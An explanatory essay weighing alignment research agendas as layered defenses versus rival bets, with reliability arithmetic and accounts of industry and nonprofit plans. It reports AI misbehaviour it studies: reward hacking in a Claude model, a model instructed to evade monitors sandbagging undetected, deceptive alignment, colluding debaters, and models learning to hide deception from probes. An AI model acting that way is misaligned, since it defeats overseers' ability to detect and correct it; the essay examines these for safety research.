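# Alignment research agendas as layers of defense or as rival bets

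## What does it mean to run alignment agendas as layers or as rival bets?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Whether the developer's, the user's or society's intentions count depends on the context.

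The problem arises because a modern AI model learns its behavior from data instead of being programmed line by line, and developers then test the model to find out how it behaves. A standard way to steer that behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But ratings are an imperfect measure of good behavior. Flattery tends to earn good ratings, so training can teach a model to flatter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong syllable count and gets only praise.

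The same gap does no harm in a haiku, but it matters much more when a system writes security software or runs experiments with little supervision. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses a worse possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a capable system could pretend to share human goals until people can no longer stop it from pursuing different ones.

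An alignment agenda is a sustained research program with its own account of how people can make AI systems act as intended. Three examples are interpretability, which studies the inside of the model; scalable oversight, which studies the supervision the model receives; and formal methods, which study what people can prove about the model or its output.

### The three agendas

Interpretability covers methods that read a model's internal workings to learn what it represents or intends. A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. In representation engineering, which Dung and Mai take as their example of the family, researchers show the model material related to a concept such as honesty, record the activations, and look for a direction in the space of activations that tracks the concept. They can then add or subtract that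 direction to change how the model behaves. The method assumes that honesty corresponds to something stable inside the model, and Dung and Mai expect that it might fail for safety-relevant behaviors that have no stable internal counterpart.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided, often with AI help. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, such as which of two answers is better, in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Debate relies on the assumption that arguing for a truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood, since each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. A judge who couldn't check a thousand lines of code might still be able to check the one line the debaters end up disagreeing about.

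Formal methods use mathematical specification and proof to show that a system or its output meets a stated condition. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that tidies up one folder on a computer. An engineer specifies in a formal language that the program must never change a file outside that folder. The AI system must deliver the program with a proof that it meets this condition, and separate software checks the proof. A valid proof covers every possible run of the program, while testing covers only a sample. The proof does not cover anything the engineer forgot to state, so the program may still delete everything inside the folder.

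Proofs about the AI model itself are harder to get. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such proofs did not yet scale to large models and that they assume testing conditions match conditions of use. Of the other two agendas, AI help for human evaluators had limited reliability, and methods that read model internals were not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. So anyone who funds alignment research or decides whether to release a system needs a policy toward several imperfect agendas at once.

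### Layers

One policy is to use the agendas together. Defense in depth means using several protections, called layers, at once, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. In its definition of *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for independent and redundant layers, so that a plant never relies exclusively on one, "no matter how robust".

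The usual picture of layered defense comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are procedures or people, such as surgeons and control room operators. Every slice has holes, but a hole in one usually does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

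Two details of Reason's account matter for AI and are easy to miss in the drawing. The holes constantly open, shut and move, and they have two kinds of origin. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, sometimes years earlier, such as alarms nobody trusts or a shift with too few staff. Chernobyl is also useful as an example because the same people disabled several layers of defense in a row.

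A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies the cheese diagram to AI safeguards. For the three agendas here, the layers could be a debate over each consequential action the system proposes, a reading of its activations while it works, and a proof checker for the code it writes. A dangerous case is one in which the system would do serious harm unless something stopped it. The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that every layer misses.

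The holes correspond to what Dung and Mai call failure modes, conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Debate has one if the two debaters collude against the judge. Representation engineering has one if a model becomes deceptive early in training, before anyone applies the method. Proof has one wherever the specification is too narrow. The holes shift here too, because developers keep replacing the model behind the slices.

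### Rival bets

The other policy treats the agendas as rivals from which one will be chosen. Engineers and managers treated competing approaches this way long before AI. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) note that it is hard to tell early on which of several approaches to an objective will turn out best. A manager can therefore pursue two or more until a clear choice is possible, which they call a parallel strategy. This can give the manager better information for the decision, keep options open, or hedge against an unsatisfactory outcome, but whether it is worth the cost of the extra teams depends on the project.

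Rival bets are agendas that funders support in parallel, expecting to choose one and drop the others. Downselection, a standard term in public procurement, is the planned decision to cut the number of funded approaches. NASA's *Definitions*, part of the agency's purchasing rules, describe down-selection as choosing the contractors for a later phase from those in the previous phase. In a variant called progressive competition, NASA awards fewer contracts at each phase until one contractor remains.

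An alignment funder could copy this by funding all three agendas for some years, keeping the two that do best, and finally building the system around one. Downselecting has to be planned. A company that lets its interpretability team shrink because the budget is tight has not downselected, because it never compared the agendas.

Dung and Mai describe an older "unitary model" of alignment, in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique to solve the problem. Treating agendas as rival bets fits this model well, because researchers spread the search over several agendas but still expect one of them to be the answer. With defense in depth, researchers no longer expect a single answer and try to get dependable protection by combining undependable techniques.

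### Redundant, rival or jointly necessary

Whether agendas should count as layers or as rival bets depends on how they are meant to be used. Two agendas are redundant if either is enough on its own. They are rivals if only one will be used. They are jointly necessary if each does a different part of the job and the result is unsafe when any part is missing.

Reliability engineers have models for machines whose parts are redundant and for machines whose parts are all necessary. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, describes a parallel model, in which a system survives the failure of a component because another is still working, and a series model, in which the system fails as soon as any component does. The NRC (2016) explains that redundancy in a power plant can be as simple as having several pumps for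 a job that one pump could do.

Take three agendas, each with a probability of 0.3 of failing, and assume for now that they fail independently. If they are redundant, the whole fails only when all three do:

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

If they are jointly necessary, the whole succeeds only when all three succeed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. So the probability that the whole fails is

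$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

That is about 24 times as high, with the same agendas and the same individual chances. In an intermediate case, any two of the three are enough, so the whole fails if exactly two fail (0.189) or all three do (0.027), for a total probability of 0.216.

A fourth redundant agenda would lower the chance of failure from 0.027 to 0.0081, while a fourth necessary one would raise it from 0.657 to about 0.76. Nobody could leave out the necessary agenda to avoid that increase, since by assumption the job needs it.

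The result depends heavily on the assumption that protections fail independently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) shows that even a small common cause, one condition that makes several protections fail together, can dominate the joint result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that when parts are positively dependent, simply multiplying their probabilities overestimates reliability if the parts are redundant and underestimates it if they must all work.

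People can call a set of methods "layers" without checking that they are redundant. By Dung and Mai's standard, techniques are redundant only if each one is meant to be sufficient for safety by itself. Many plausible combinations do not meet this standard. For example, a system might use the proof checker to confine file access, human judges with AI help to decide whether its advice is sound, and a reading of its activations to look for attempts to mislead those judges. Each method covers something the others don't, since an honest system can give bad advice and a program that stays inside its folder can still contain a lie in its documentation. If safety requires all three methods to work, the probability of failure is closer to 0.657, the chance that at least one fails, than to 0.027, the chance that all three fail.

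The relation between two agendas can also change. Debate and representation engineering are redundant if a developer uses both to catch the same lies, but they become rivals if the developer has the money or time to build only one of them into the next model.

### One formula, two events

Rival bets seem to give the same low probability of total failure as redundant layers. If three research programs each have a 0.3 chance of coming to nothing, the chance that all three do is again 0.027. Both calculations multiply probabilities, but the probabilities are of different events.

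For layers, failure means missing a dangerous case in a running system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers the case of attacks. If layer $i$ fails to stop a given attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. For bets, failure means that a research program produces no usable method. If program $i$ fails with probability $q_i$, and the programs also fail independently, the funder ends up with no usable method with probability $\prod_i q_i$.

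Whether 0.027 is low enough depends on what it is the probability of. If it is the chance that a long research effort produces nothing, it is about one in 37, and many funders would be happy with that. If it is a joint miss rate, 27 of every thousand dangerous cases get past every layer. A system that meets a hundred such cases, each with that chance of getting through, has about a 94 percent chance of letting at least one through.

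The two probabilities also come from different kinds of evidence. An evaluator can estimate a miss rate by staging dangerous cases and counting how many get past, although staged cases may not resemble real ones. No one can rerun a research program many times and count the outcomes, so $q_i$ remains a judgment about a single event.

A layer's marginal contribution is how much it lowers the joint miss rate of the layers already in place. If each layer misses 0.3 of the time, independently of the others, the first lowers the joint rate by 0.7, the second by 0.21, and the third by 0.063. When agendas are rival bets, one that loses contributes nothing to the running system, however good it was.

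Arguments for defense in depth can conflate a technique being unsound with a working technique missing one case. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. But several of the failure modes they list, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, concern how the technology develops. These may undermine a technique across a whole generation of models, which is closer to a bet failing than to a layer missing one case. Their figure makes sense as the chance that all ten techniques turn out to be unsound, but not as the rate at which harmful actions get past ten working safeguards.

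A fuller comparison needs both events. Suppose each program has a 0.3 chance of coming to nothing, and each method that does work still misses 30 percent of dangerous cases. Suppose also that all the methods can run in one system, and leave cost aside. A layer then lets a given case through either because its program came to nothing or because the working method missed it, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Three layers let it through with probability 0.51³, or about 0.13. Under downselection, there is no method at all with probability 0.027. Otherwise there is one method, which misses 30 percent:

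$$0.027 + 0.973 \times 0.3 \approx 0.32$$

So the bets let through more than twice as many dangerous cases as the layers. If any method that works at all misses nothing, however, both policies give exactly 0.027. In this simple model, layers have an advantage only because the winning method is imperfect. A person who expects some agenda to solve alignment outright has little reason to fund the others once it has done so, while a person who expects only partial successes has a strong reason to fund them.

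Running several programs reduces the risk of having nothing to choose from, but after downselection the system relies only on the winner, and the dropped programs offer it no protection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Developers or regulators can use it to make important decisions, such as whether to deploy the system. Good results from a dropped agenda don't belong in the safety case, because the system doesn't use that agenda.

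A funder can reduce the loss by keeping a dropped agenda as a reserve method, ready for use if the chosen one fails. NIST's handbook calls the equivalent for machines a standby model, in which a spare unit stays off until it has to replace a failed one. Dung and Mai give the example that if AI systems began to show serious resistance to being shut down, it would help to have a different training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. A reserve method helps only if someone notices that the method in use has failed, and it does nothing about the dangerous cases that got through before then.

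## Who argues for layers, who argues for bets, and on what grounds?

People who argue for layers usually doubt that any single alignment method will be dependable enough to use alone. They point out that engineers add safety margins and spare supports to a bridge so that it still stands when one support gives way. Computer security is a closer comparison, because its dangers come from opponents who search for weaknesses. Companies mostly rely on overlapping defenses and on paying people to attack their systems, and rarely prove those systems secure. Supporters of layers therefore wouldn't drop an alignment method just because it can fail. They care more about how much safety it adds for the resources it takes, and how often it fails in the same cases as other methods.

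Interpretability is a good test of this view because some researchers hoped it would be the one dependable safeguard. A deceptive model can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation should be much harder. Dung and Mai cite the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in 2025 for treating interpretability as one layer in a larger defense.

The case for this more modest role is fairly strong. A model can spread one concept over many of its components, and researchers have no independent record of what it is computing to check their reading against. Finding a pattern that tracks deception gives them evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule deception out. An unreliable reading is still useful, though, if it goes wrong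 in different cases from the other checks. Probes, which are simple detectors for a known pattern in the activations, also take very little compute, so a developer can run them on everything and pass the suspicious cases to a slower check that uses more resources.

### The bumpers plan

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* turns the case for layers into a procedure. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Its author writes in a personal capacity but says the idea has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

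Developers take a model trained on large amounts of text and train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel. Some methods read the model's internals, and others use prompts that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developers look for the cause in the training data and logs, rewind the training as far as needed, change something and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or until they keep failing in the same way and have to change plans. After release, they monitor the model for problems the audits missed.

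The essay gives a small example from practice. While Anthropic was training its model Claude 3.7, evaluations showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model earned the reward without doing the task properly. Changes to the training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and Anthropic judged the model worth releasing anyway.

No single bumper would be robust enough to rely on, but the author expects about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, to catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in a plausible early AGI. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its internal representations and its written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from the many staged ones, while people about as capable as the model spot-checked its work.

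The author bases this number on a judgment about how hard evasion would be, not on measured miss rates. The essay proposes a test in which researchers who know every bumper build a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. Success would show that the bumpers need work, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because there are many misaligned models the researchers didn't build.

Some later evidence counts against one of the bumpers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports tests in which researchers told the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on certain sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Because Astra was following instructions, the tests don't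 show that it would evade monitors unprompted, and they don't measure how it would fare against half a dozen different audits. But written reasoning makes several of the bumpers more effective, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning weakens more than one of them.

The plan depends on two guesses: that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through it is very likely aligned. The second is harder to check, because each round also favors models that the audits can't catch. The author expects both guesses to become doubtful as capabilities increase. The loop might never end once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, because existing methods may no longer align them. If systems become substantially superhuman at reasoning about AI safety, the loop might end with a model that has found a way past the bumpers that no human tester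 could have thought of. The author hopes that early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. Until then, developers would largely give up on highly confident, principled arguments that their models are safe.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the term

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth as one of five core principles. The company applies it to both alignment failures and attacks by people, and thinks no single intervention is likely to be the solution. Some layers are part of training, such as teaching a model safety values and resistance to hostile inputs, while others surround the model, such as monitoring and information security. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the safeguards for a long-running internal model around defense in depth.

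OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes separate defenses for two ways Astra's hacking ability could do harm. To counter misuse by people, OpenAI combines trained refusals, automatic classifiers and later detection of abuse. For unauthorized actions by the model itself, it relies first on alignment and then on monitoring, which it calls its "second layer of defense". OpenAI says monitoring cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase, and it hopes future models will never trigger the monitoring.

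Google DeepMind has extended its use of the term "defense in depth." Its plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has two lines of defense against misalignment. The company first tries to build an aligned model, partly through scalable oversight, and then uses monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. Interpretability can make these measures more effective. Dung and Mai note, though, that the company explicitly appeals to defense in depth when discussing misuse.

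By June 2026 the company was using the term for misalignment too. Google DeepMind's *How we’re securing internal systems against increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents that work inside Google. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the company treats such agents as potential rogue insiders and acknowledges that it may never fully solve alignment. Interpretability remains a supporting tool. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes how the safety team uses it to audit models, improve monitoring and speed up other safety work.

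So both companies now write about defense in depth against misalignment as well as misuse, but their layers are mostly alignment training and monitoring. Neither company describes interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods as three separate barriers, and OpenAI mentions formal verification only as something future AI might make practical. If monitoring can't replace alignment, the two also aren't redundant by Dung and Mai's standard.

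### Resolution's portfolio

The clearest recent case for bets comes from Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the founders want reasons to expect that it will behave well. They think the experimental programs at AI companies are unlikely to provide those reasons. They consider most of these programs reactive, in that researchers see bad behavior and find a fix that works, but don't learn when it will stop working.

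Resolution is looking for two kinds of reasons, a better scientific understanding of how training shapes a model and an asymptotic guarantee. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training procedure such as debate reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but hopes to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then move actual training as close to those assumptions as possible.

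Its founders don't know of any approach of either kind that is highly likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many. All of the bets could fail, and any success would raise confidence. Suppose there are six, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

which may well be worth paying for. Six layers that each caught only 10 percent of dangerous cases would let through 53 percent of them, and nobody should rely on that. This is why a portfolio can include long shots, while each bumper has to work fairly well.

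Resolution expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another, and it doesn't intend to pick a winner, so its programs are not quite rival bets in that sense. But it doesn't need every program to work, and it can fund ideas that would make poor layers of defense today.

The founders also say that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical. This is one reason they want to stay independent, since a researcher who joins a company to try something different may get drawn into urgent work on current systems. They worry that the same could happen at Resolution. Their other reason for independence is that they can warn people more loudly from outside the companies if they find only obstacles to alignment.

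Resolution is recruiting staff and raising money, so it has an interest in making the companies' research look narrow, and it doesn't back the charge with a count of projects. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger lists nine directions for work on the hard parts of alignment. Nine doesn't look like too few, though none of them is chiefly mathematical theory. The charge makes more sense if a bet means a whole way of gaining confidence. By that definition, six bumpers are six layers but one bet, because they all depend on finding and fixing problems by trial and error.

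### Irving's reasons

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, said the leading companies plan to train a good character into their models, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor closely for bad behavior. Irving thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will. All the evidence so far comes from systems that people can still supervise, and he expects a sudden shift somewhere past human level.

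He has seen training carry over badly on a small scale. Around 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He also gives the example of the board game Go, where a program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A supervisor weaker than the model might be fooled in the same way and reward behavior that only looks good.

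The Sparrow example is old, and a more capable model may be much better at applying a rule about answers when it writes poems. Irving grants that models generalize better as they improve, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on this generalization as heavily as the companies do.

He favors theory partly because the companies do hardly any of it. Researchers can also model a superintelligent system mathematically and work out which training methods would work on it before it exists. AI may speed this up, since a proof gives an automated researcher a clear sign of success. A correct proof about a simplified model can still miss what matters in the real system. Resolution accepts this and wants to test its theories with experiments.

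When asked whether Resolution would put everything into one bet if time got very short, Irving gave three reasons against it. Spending more on the same area usually brings diminishing returns. People may still disagree about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model, so there would be no agreed moment to narrow down. And staff need to know that they won't suddenly lose their jobs or resources. The last reason is about running a good organization, but the first two would apply to any funder considering whether to narrow its bets.

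### Objections to defense in depth

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD (2025), reports becoming suspicious of the idea because people only ever seemed to recommend it. Delaney grants that layers let people with different skills contribute, and that even a layer that fails to stop an attacker may delay them or raise an alarm. But Delaney also makes several objections, and the most important one for AI is about capable adversaries.

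An intelligent opponent can look for the weak point in each layer, and a sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. No pile of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a state's best hackers. Take six layers that each miss 30 percent of ordinary dangerous cases, independently of each other. Suppose that in one case out of ten the AI system is capable enough to get past every layer of this quality. The joint miss rate is then

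$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^6 \approx 0.101$$

Six more such layers would only bring it down to about 0.100. A single layer that missed 5 percent of all cases would do better than the twelve together.

The other objections don't depend on an adversary. More layers make the whole defense harder to think about, and they may interfere with each other. Some layers can also be much better value for money than others. OscarD suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, faster vaccine testing and approval might have been a better investment than the many other protective measures. The apparent difficulty of aligning superintelligence may also discourage researchers from really trying, leading them to build smaller and less important defenses instead.

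In the comments, Chris Leong supports the objection about weak layers with the analogy that nobody can stop a tank by lining up six children in front of it. Another commenter, zeshen, replies that in safety engineering, layered defense has never meant choosing many poor barriers over one good one. Engineers add barriers because even a great barrier sometimes fails. OscarD answers that resources are limited, so people do have to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both points are right, but they concern different decisions. Adding a good barrier to an existing one can hardly hurt if it requires no extra resources and doesn't interfere. Dividing a fixed budget among more barriers can make each of them too weak to matter.

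Defenders of layers also have a partial answer to the problem of capable adversaries. An AI system may not know which checks its developers use, and it can't easily find out without triggering one. Some safeguards also limit what the system can do, which makes the others harder to beat. These defenses work better against a system near human level than against one that can work them out for itself. OscarD still thinks weakly correlated layers would be very useful, and doesn't ask anyone to stop any particular work.

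### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment will turn out to be. Hubinger uses a scale from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, on which alignment might be trivial, as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo moon program, or as hard as P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger expects developers to manage if they only have to train away bad behavior they can easily detect, a problem he puts near the easy end of the scale. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible.

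The Anthropic essay focuses mainly on intermediate difficulty, where alignment is neither trivial nor out of reach of existing methods. Layers also help most in this range. Almost any sensible policy will work if alignment is easy. If it is very hard, all the existing methods may fail on the same systems, and a new idea is more useful than another layer.

People also disagree about how much we can learn from today's models. OpenAI used to think AGI would arrive as a sudden break that developers could only practice for. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Irving expects a shift past human level, which is close to the view OpenAI gave up.

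Hubinger is somewhere between them. He considers most current models pretty well aligned, but thinks developers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems, because people can still read and judge what a model did, and the misaligned models seen so far tend to reveal their misalignment in their written reasoning. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a model for gathering power. Developers had done little of that training when he wrote in late 2025. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that there is more evidence about the hard parts than Hubinger suggests, because the way developers build today's models has already shown that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimization. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic expectations, but we can't infer much from it about the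 effects of long-task training, which has mostly yet to happen.

Irving also argues that trial and error might fail for alignment even if it keeps working for capabilities. When developers make a mistake in capability training, they get a weak model, and they eventually notice and fix the mistake. When they make a mistake in aligning a superintelligent model, the model may take over before they can try again. This difference would matter even if both kinds of mistake happened 20 percent of the time. The bumpers plan depends on catching mistakes while they are still reversible, which is why its author limits it to systems around human level.

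Both sides think time is short, but they are preparing for different systems. The Anthropic essay argues that a definitive solution could take many years and that competition won't let developers wait for one, so they should get good at catching errors. Its bumpers are for the first AIs that can do research at a human level. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and he wants to spend that time on theory because he doubts that trial and error will carry over to it. Resolution's bets are for the systems that come after the first human-level AI researchers.

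The two plans could therefore follow one another, if early AGI systems can do the research that superintelligence requires. Resolution is also counting on automated research, but isn't confident that it will work in time. Hubinger supports it too, but wants people to keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because they may have to solve some of them before they can trust an automated researcher. He would keep external safeguards as a second layer of defense in case that work isn't finished in time.

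## Can interpretability, scalable oversight and formal methods work in one system?

Anthropic's bumpers and Resolution's portfolio both need different kinds of methods to help each other. Whether the methods can do so depends on how developers build a model. Suppose a company wants a model for an electricity network operator. The model will write control software, propose grid settings and advise the engineers on duty.

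### From pretraining to deployment

An AI company first pretrains a model on large amounts of text, which gives it most of its capabilities. The company then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and finally applies reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dung and Mai call this the predominant pipeline and point out that the later stages mostly bring out and streamline what the model can already do.

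Scalable oversight belongs in these later stages, where the model needs feedback. The engineers can't judge every piece of advice about the grid, so the company might train the model on grades from a second AI system, which checks the answers against written principles. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Or it might try weak-to-strong generalization, in which the model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor and, ideally, learns the pattern behind them without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Both methods rest on the assumptions that judging an answer is easier than producing it and that good behavior in training carries over to real use.

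Interpretability methods examine an existing model, so they serve as an audit during and after fine-tuning. They can also help trace a warning sign to its cause. Anthropic's essay suggests combining interpretability with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. After release, the company can keep running the checks that need less compute.

Formal methods apply to what the model produces. A proof checker can accept or reject the control software, and its results could also be used as a training signal. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple suggests that AI companies could train models on tasks that require verified code. Dalrymple expects these tasks to be much harder to reward-hack than ordinary coding tests.

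| Agenda | Where it acts | What it takes in | What it gives out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model's answers and a judge, often with AI help | A reward or a label | Judging is easier than doing, and good behavior carries over to real use |
| Interpretability | Audits, then monitoring | Activations and examples of a concept | A warning, or a clue to its cause | The concept has a stable internal counterpart that the model hasn't learned to hide |
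| Formal methods | Code, outputs and narrow components | A specification, the code and a proof | Acceptance or rejection | The specification says what people want, and any model of the surroundings is accurate |

A company can use all three on one model because each takes different inputs. But it has to decide what to do when their results conflict. Suppose a probe signals deception while the model writes a program, and the proof of that program is valid. The engineers can still trust that the program meets its specification, but they should doubt the program's documentation, and the specification too if the model helped write it.

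### How one method can fill another's gaps

Resolution aims for closer cooperation than this. One of its examples pairs scalable oversight with learning theory, the study of what a network learns from its data and when. Learning theory might help developers identify which training settings matter, such as the period in which an intervention most affects later behavior, but it can't help them decide what behavior to target. Scalable oversight can help with that, but good judgments take a lot of effort to produce, and without the theory developers might use them where they make little difference.

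Debate is another example. Theorists have proved, under idealized assumptions, that honest arguing wins at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. But training changes a model in small steps and may settle somewhere else. If it can't reach the safe equilibrium, the proof is useless to the developer. Learning theory and game theory could help predict where training will settle. Experiments have provided little evidence about this so far because, as Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate.

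Irving also described an unsolved problem. When he was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Debaters found they could win with a long, complicated, false argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the other could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it. Irving expects that any form of scalable oversight could run into such obfuscated arguments once models are too capable for people to supervise reliably.

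Interpretability might help the judge in a debate between AI models. If a debater deliberately defends a false answer, its activations could show that it represents the answer as false, even when nobody can find the faulty step in its argument. This wouldn't help if the debater represented the answer as true.

Filling a gap is different from adding a layer. Say debate has a 0.2 chance of working by itself and a 0.5 chance if learning theory succeeds, and learning theory has a 0.4 chance of success. The chance that debate works is then

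$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

That is well above 0.2, but the finished system still has only one barrier. The benefit is also unproven so far, and Resolution's main evidence for it is that its two founding teams found their work complementary.

### How one method can spoil another

Each round of retraining in the bumpers plan selects somewhat for models that evade the audits, as Anthropic's essay acknowledges. The essay considers it plausible that developers with excellent versions of every audit on its list could repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, the process could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

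The danger depends a great deal on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and miss 5 percent of misaligned ones. If 90 percent of training attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 0.006$$

If only 10 percent of attempts produce an aligned model, the same audits give

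$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.31$$

As long as the attempts are independent, more rounds don't change either figure. But developers can learn from the results which situation they are in. Five failed audits in a row would happen about 46 percent of the time in the bad case and less than once in 100,000 times in the good one. So a developer who passes on the sixth attempt should be much more worried than one who passes on the first.

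Real attempts aren't independent, because developers change something each time. If they remove the cause of the problem, the next attempt is more likely to produce an aligned model. If they remove only the signs of it, audits become less likely to catch it. If the miss rate rose to 30 percent in the bad case, about 73 percent of the models that pass would be misaligned. This is why the essay recommends that developers look for the cause before retraining, although they may not be able to tell whether they have found it.

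The pressure is more direct when developers train on the audit itself, for example by rewarding the grid model whenever a probe finds no deception in its activations. The model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Dung and Mai consider this risk a key concern about representation engineering, especially when developers combine it with training.

Training can also unintentionally damage a safeguard. Irving told 80,000 Hours about work at the UK AI Security Institute in which training a model to behave consistently could make its written reasoning harder to follow. Other researchers avoided the problem with lighter training that only matched statistics between different modes of behavior. Such interference may therefore be avoidable, but a developer has to test for it after each change.

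Keeping some audits out of training altogether is a sensible precaution. The drawback is that a probe that could have improved the model is then used only to measure it. The protection is also partial, because developers who retrain a model after it fails an audit are using the result to shape training, even if they never turn it into a reward.

### Methods that need a different kind of model

Some alignment methods won't fit into the company's pipeline. Dung and Mai find that learning from human or AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability are largely compatible with the pipeline and with each other. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its capabilities and its alignment in the same process, and a design called Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods.

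Iterated amplification shows the problem most clearly. A person splits a hard task into easier ones that weak AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system to reproduce the combined result. Then they repeat the process with the stronger system. The safety argument is that everything the system can do comes from human supervision. But a pretrained model learns most of what it can do from text, before the supervision starts. Adding amplification afterwards might still improve the model, but this safety argument would no longer apply.

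Debate is a less clear case, because Dung and Mai expect that developers would probably pretrain a model before teaching it to debate. They want researchers to find out whether a small amount of debate training within the usual pipeline could stop deception from developing early. They think debate and representation engineering would make a promising pair if they are compatible. As of 2025, they knew of no highly capable general model trained this way. So debate's conflict with the pipeline may be an engineering problem, while amplification's conflict with it affects the reason for trusting amplification.

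Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would explain observations and answer questions with stated uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. The long-term plan is to train its two main parts, a model of the world and an engine for answering questions, from scratch. The grid company couldn't add this to a model it already had, so it would have to choose between designs. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

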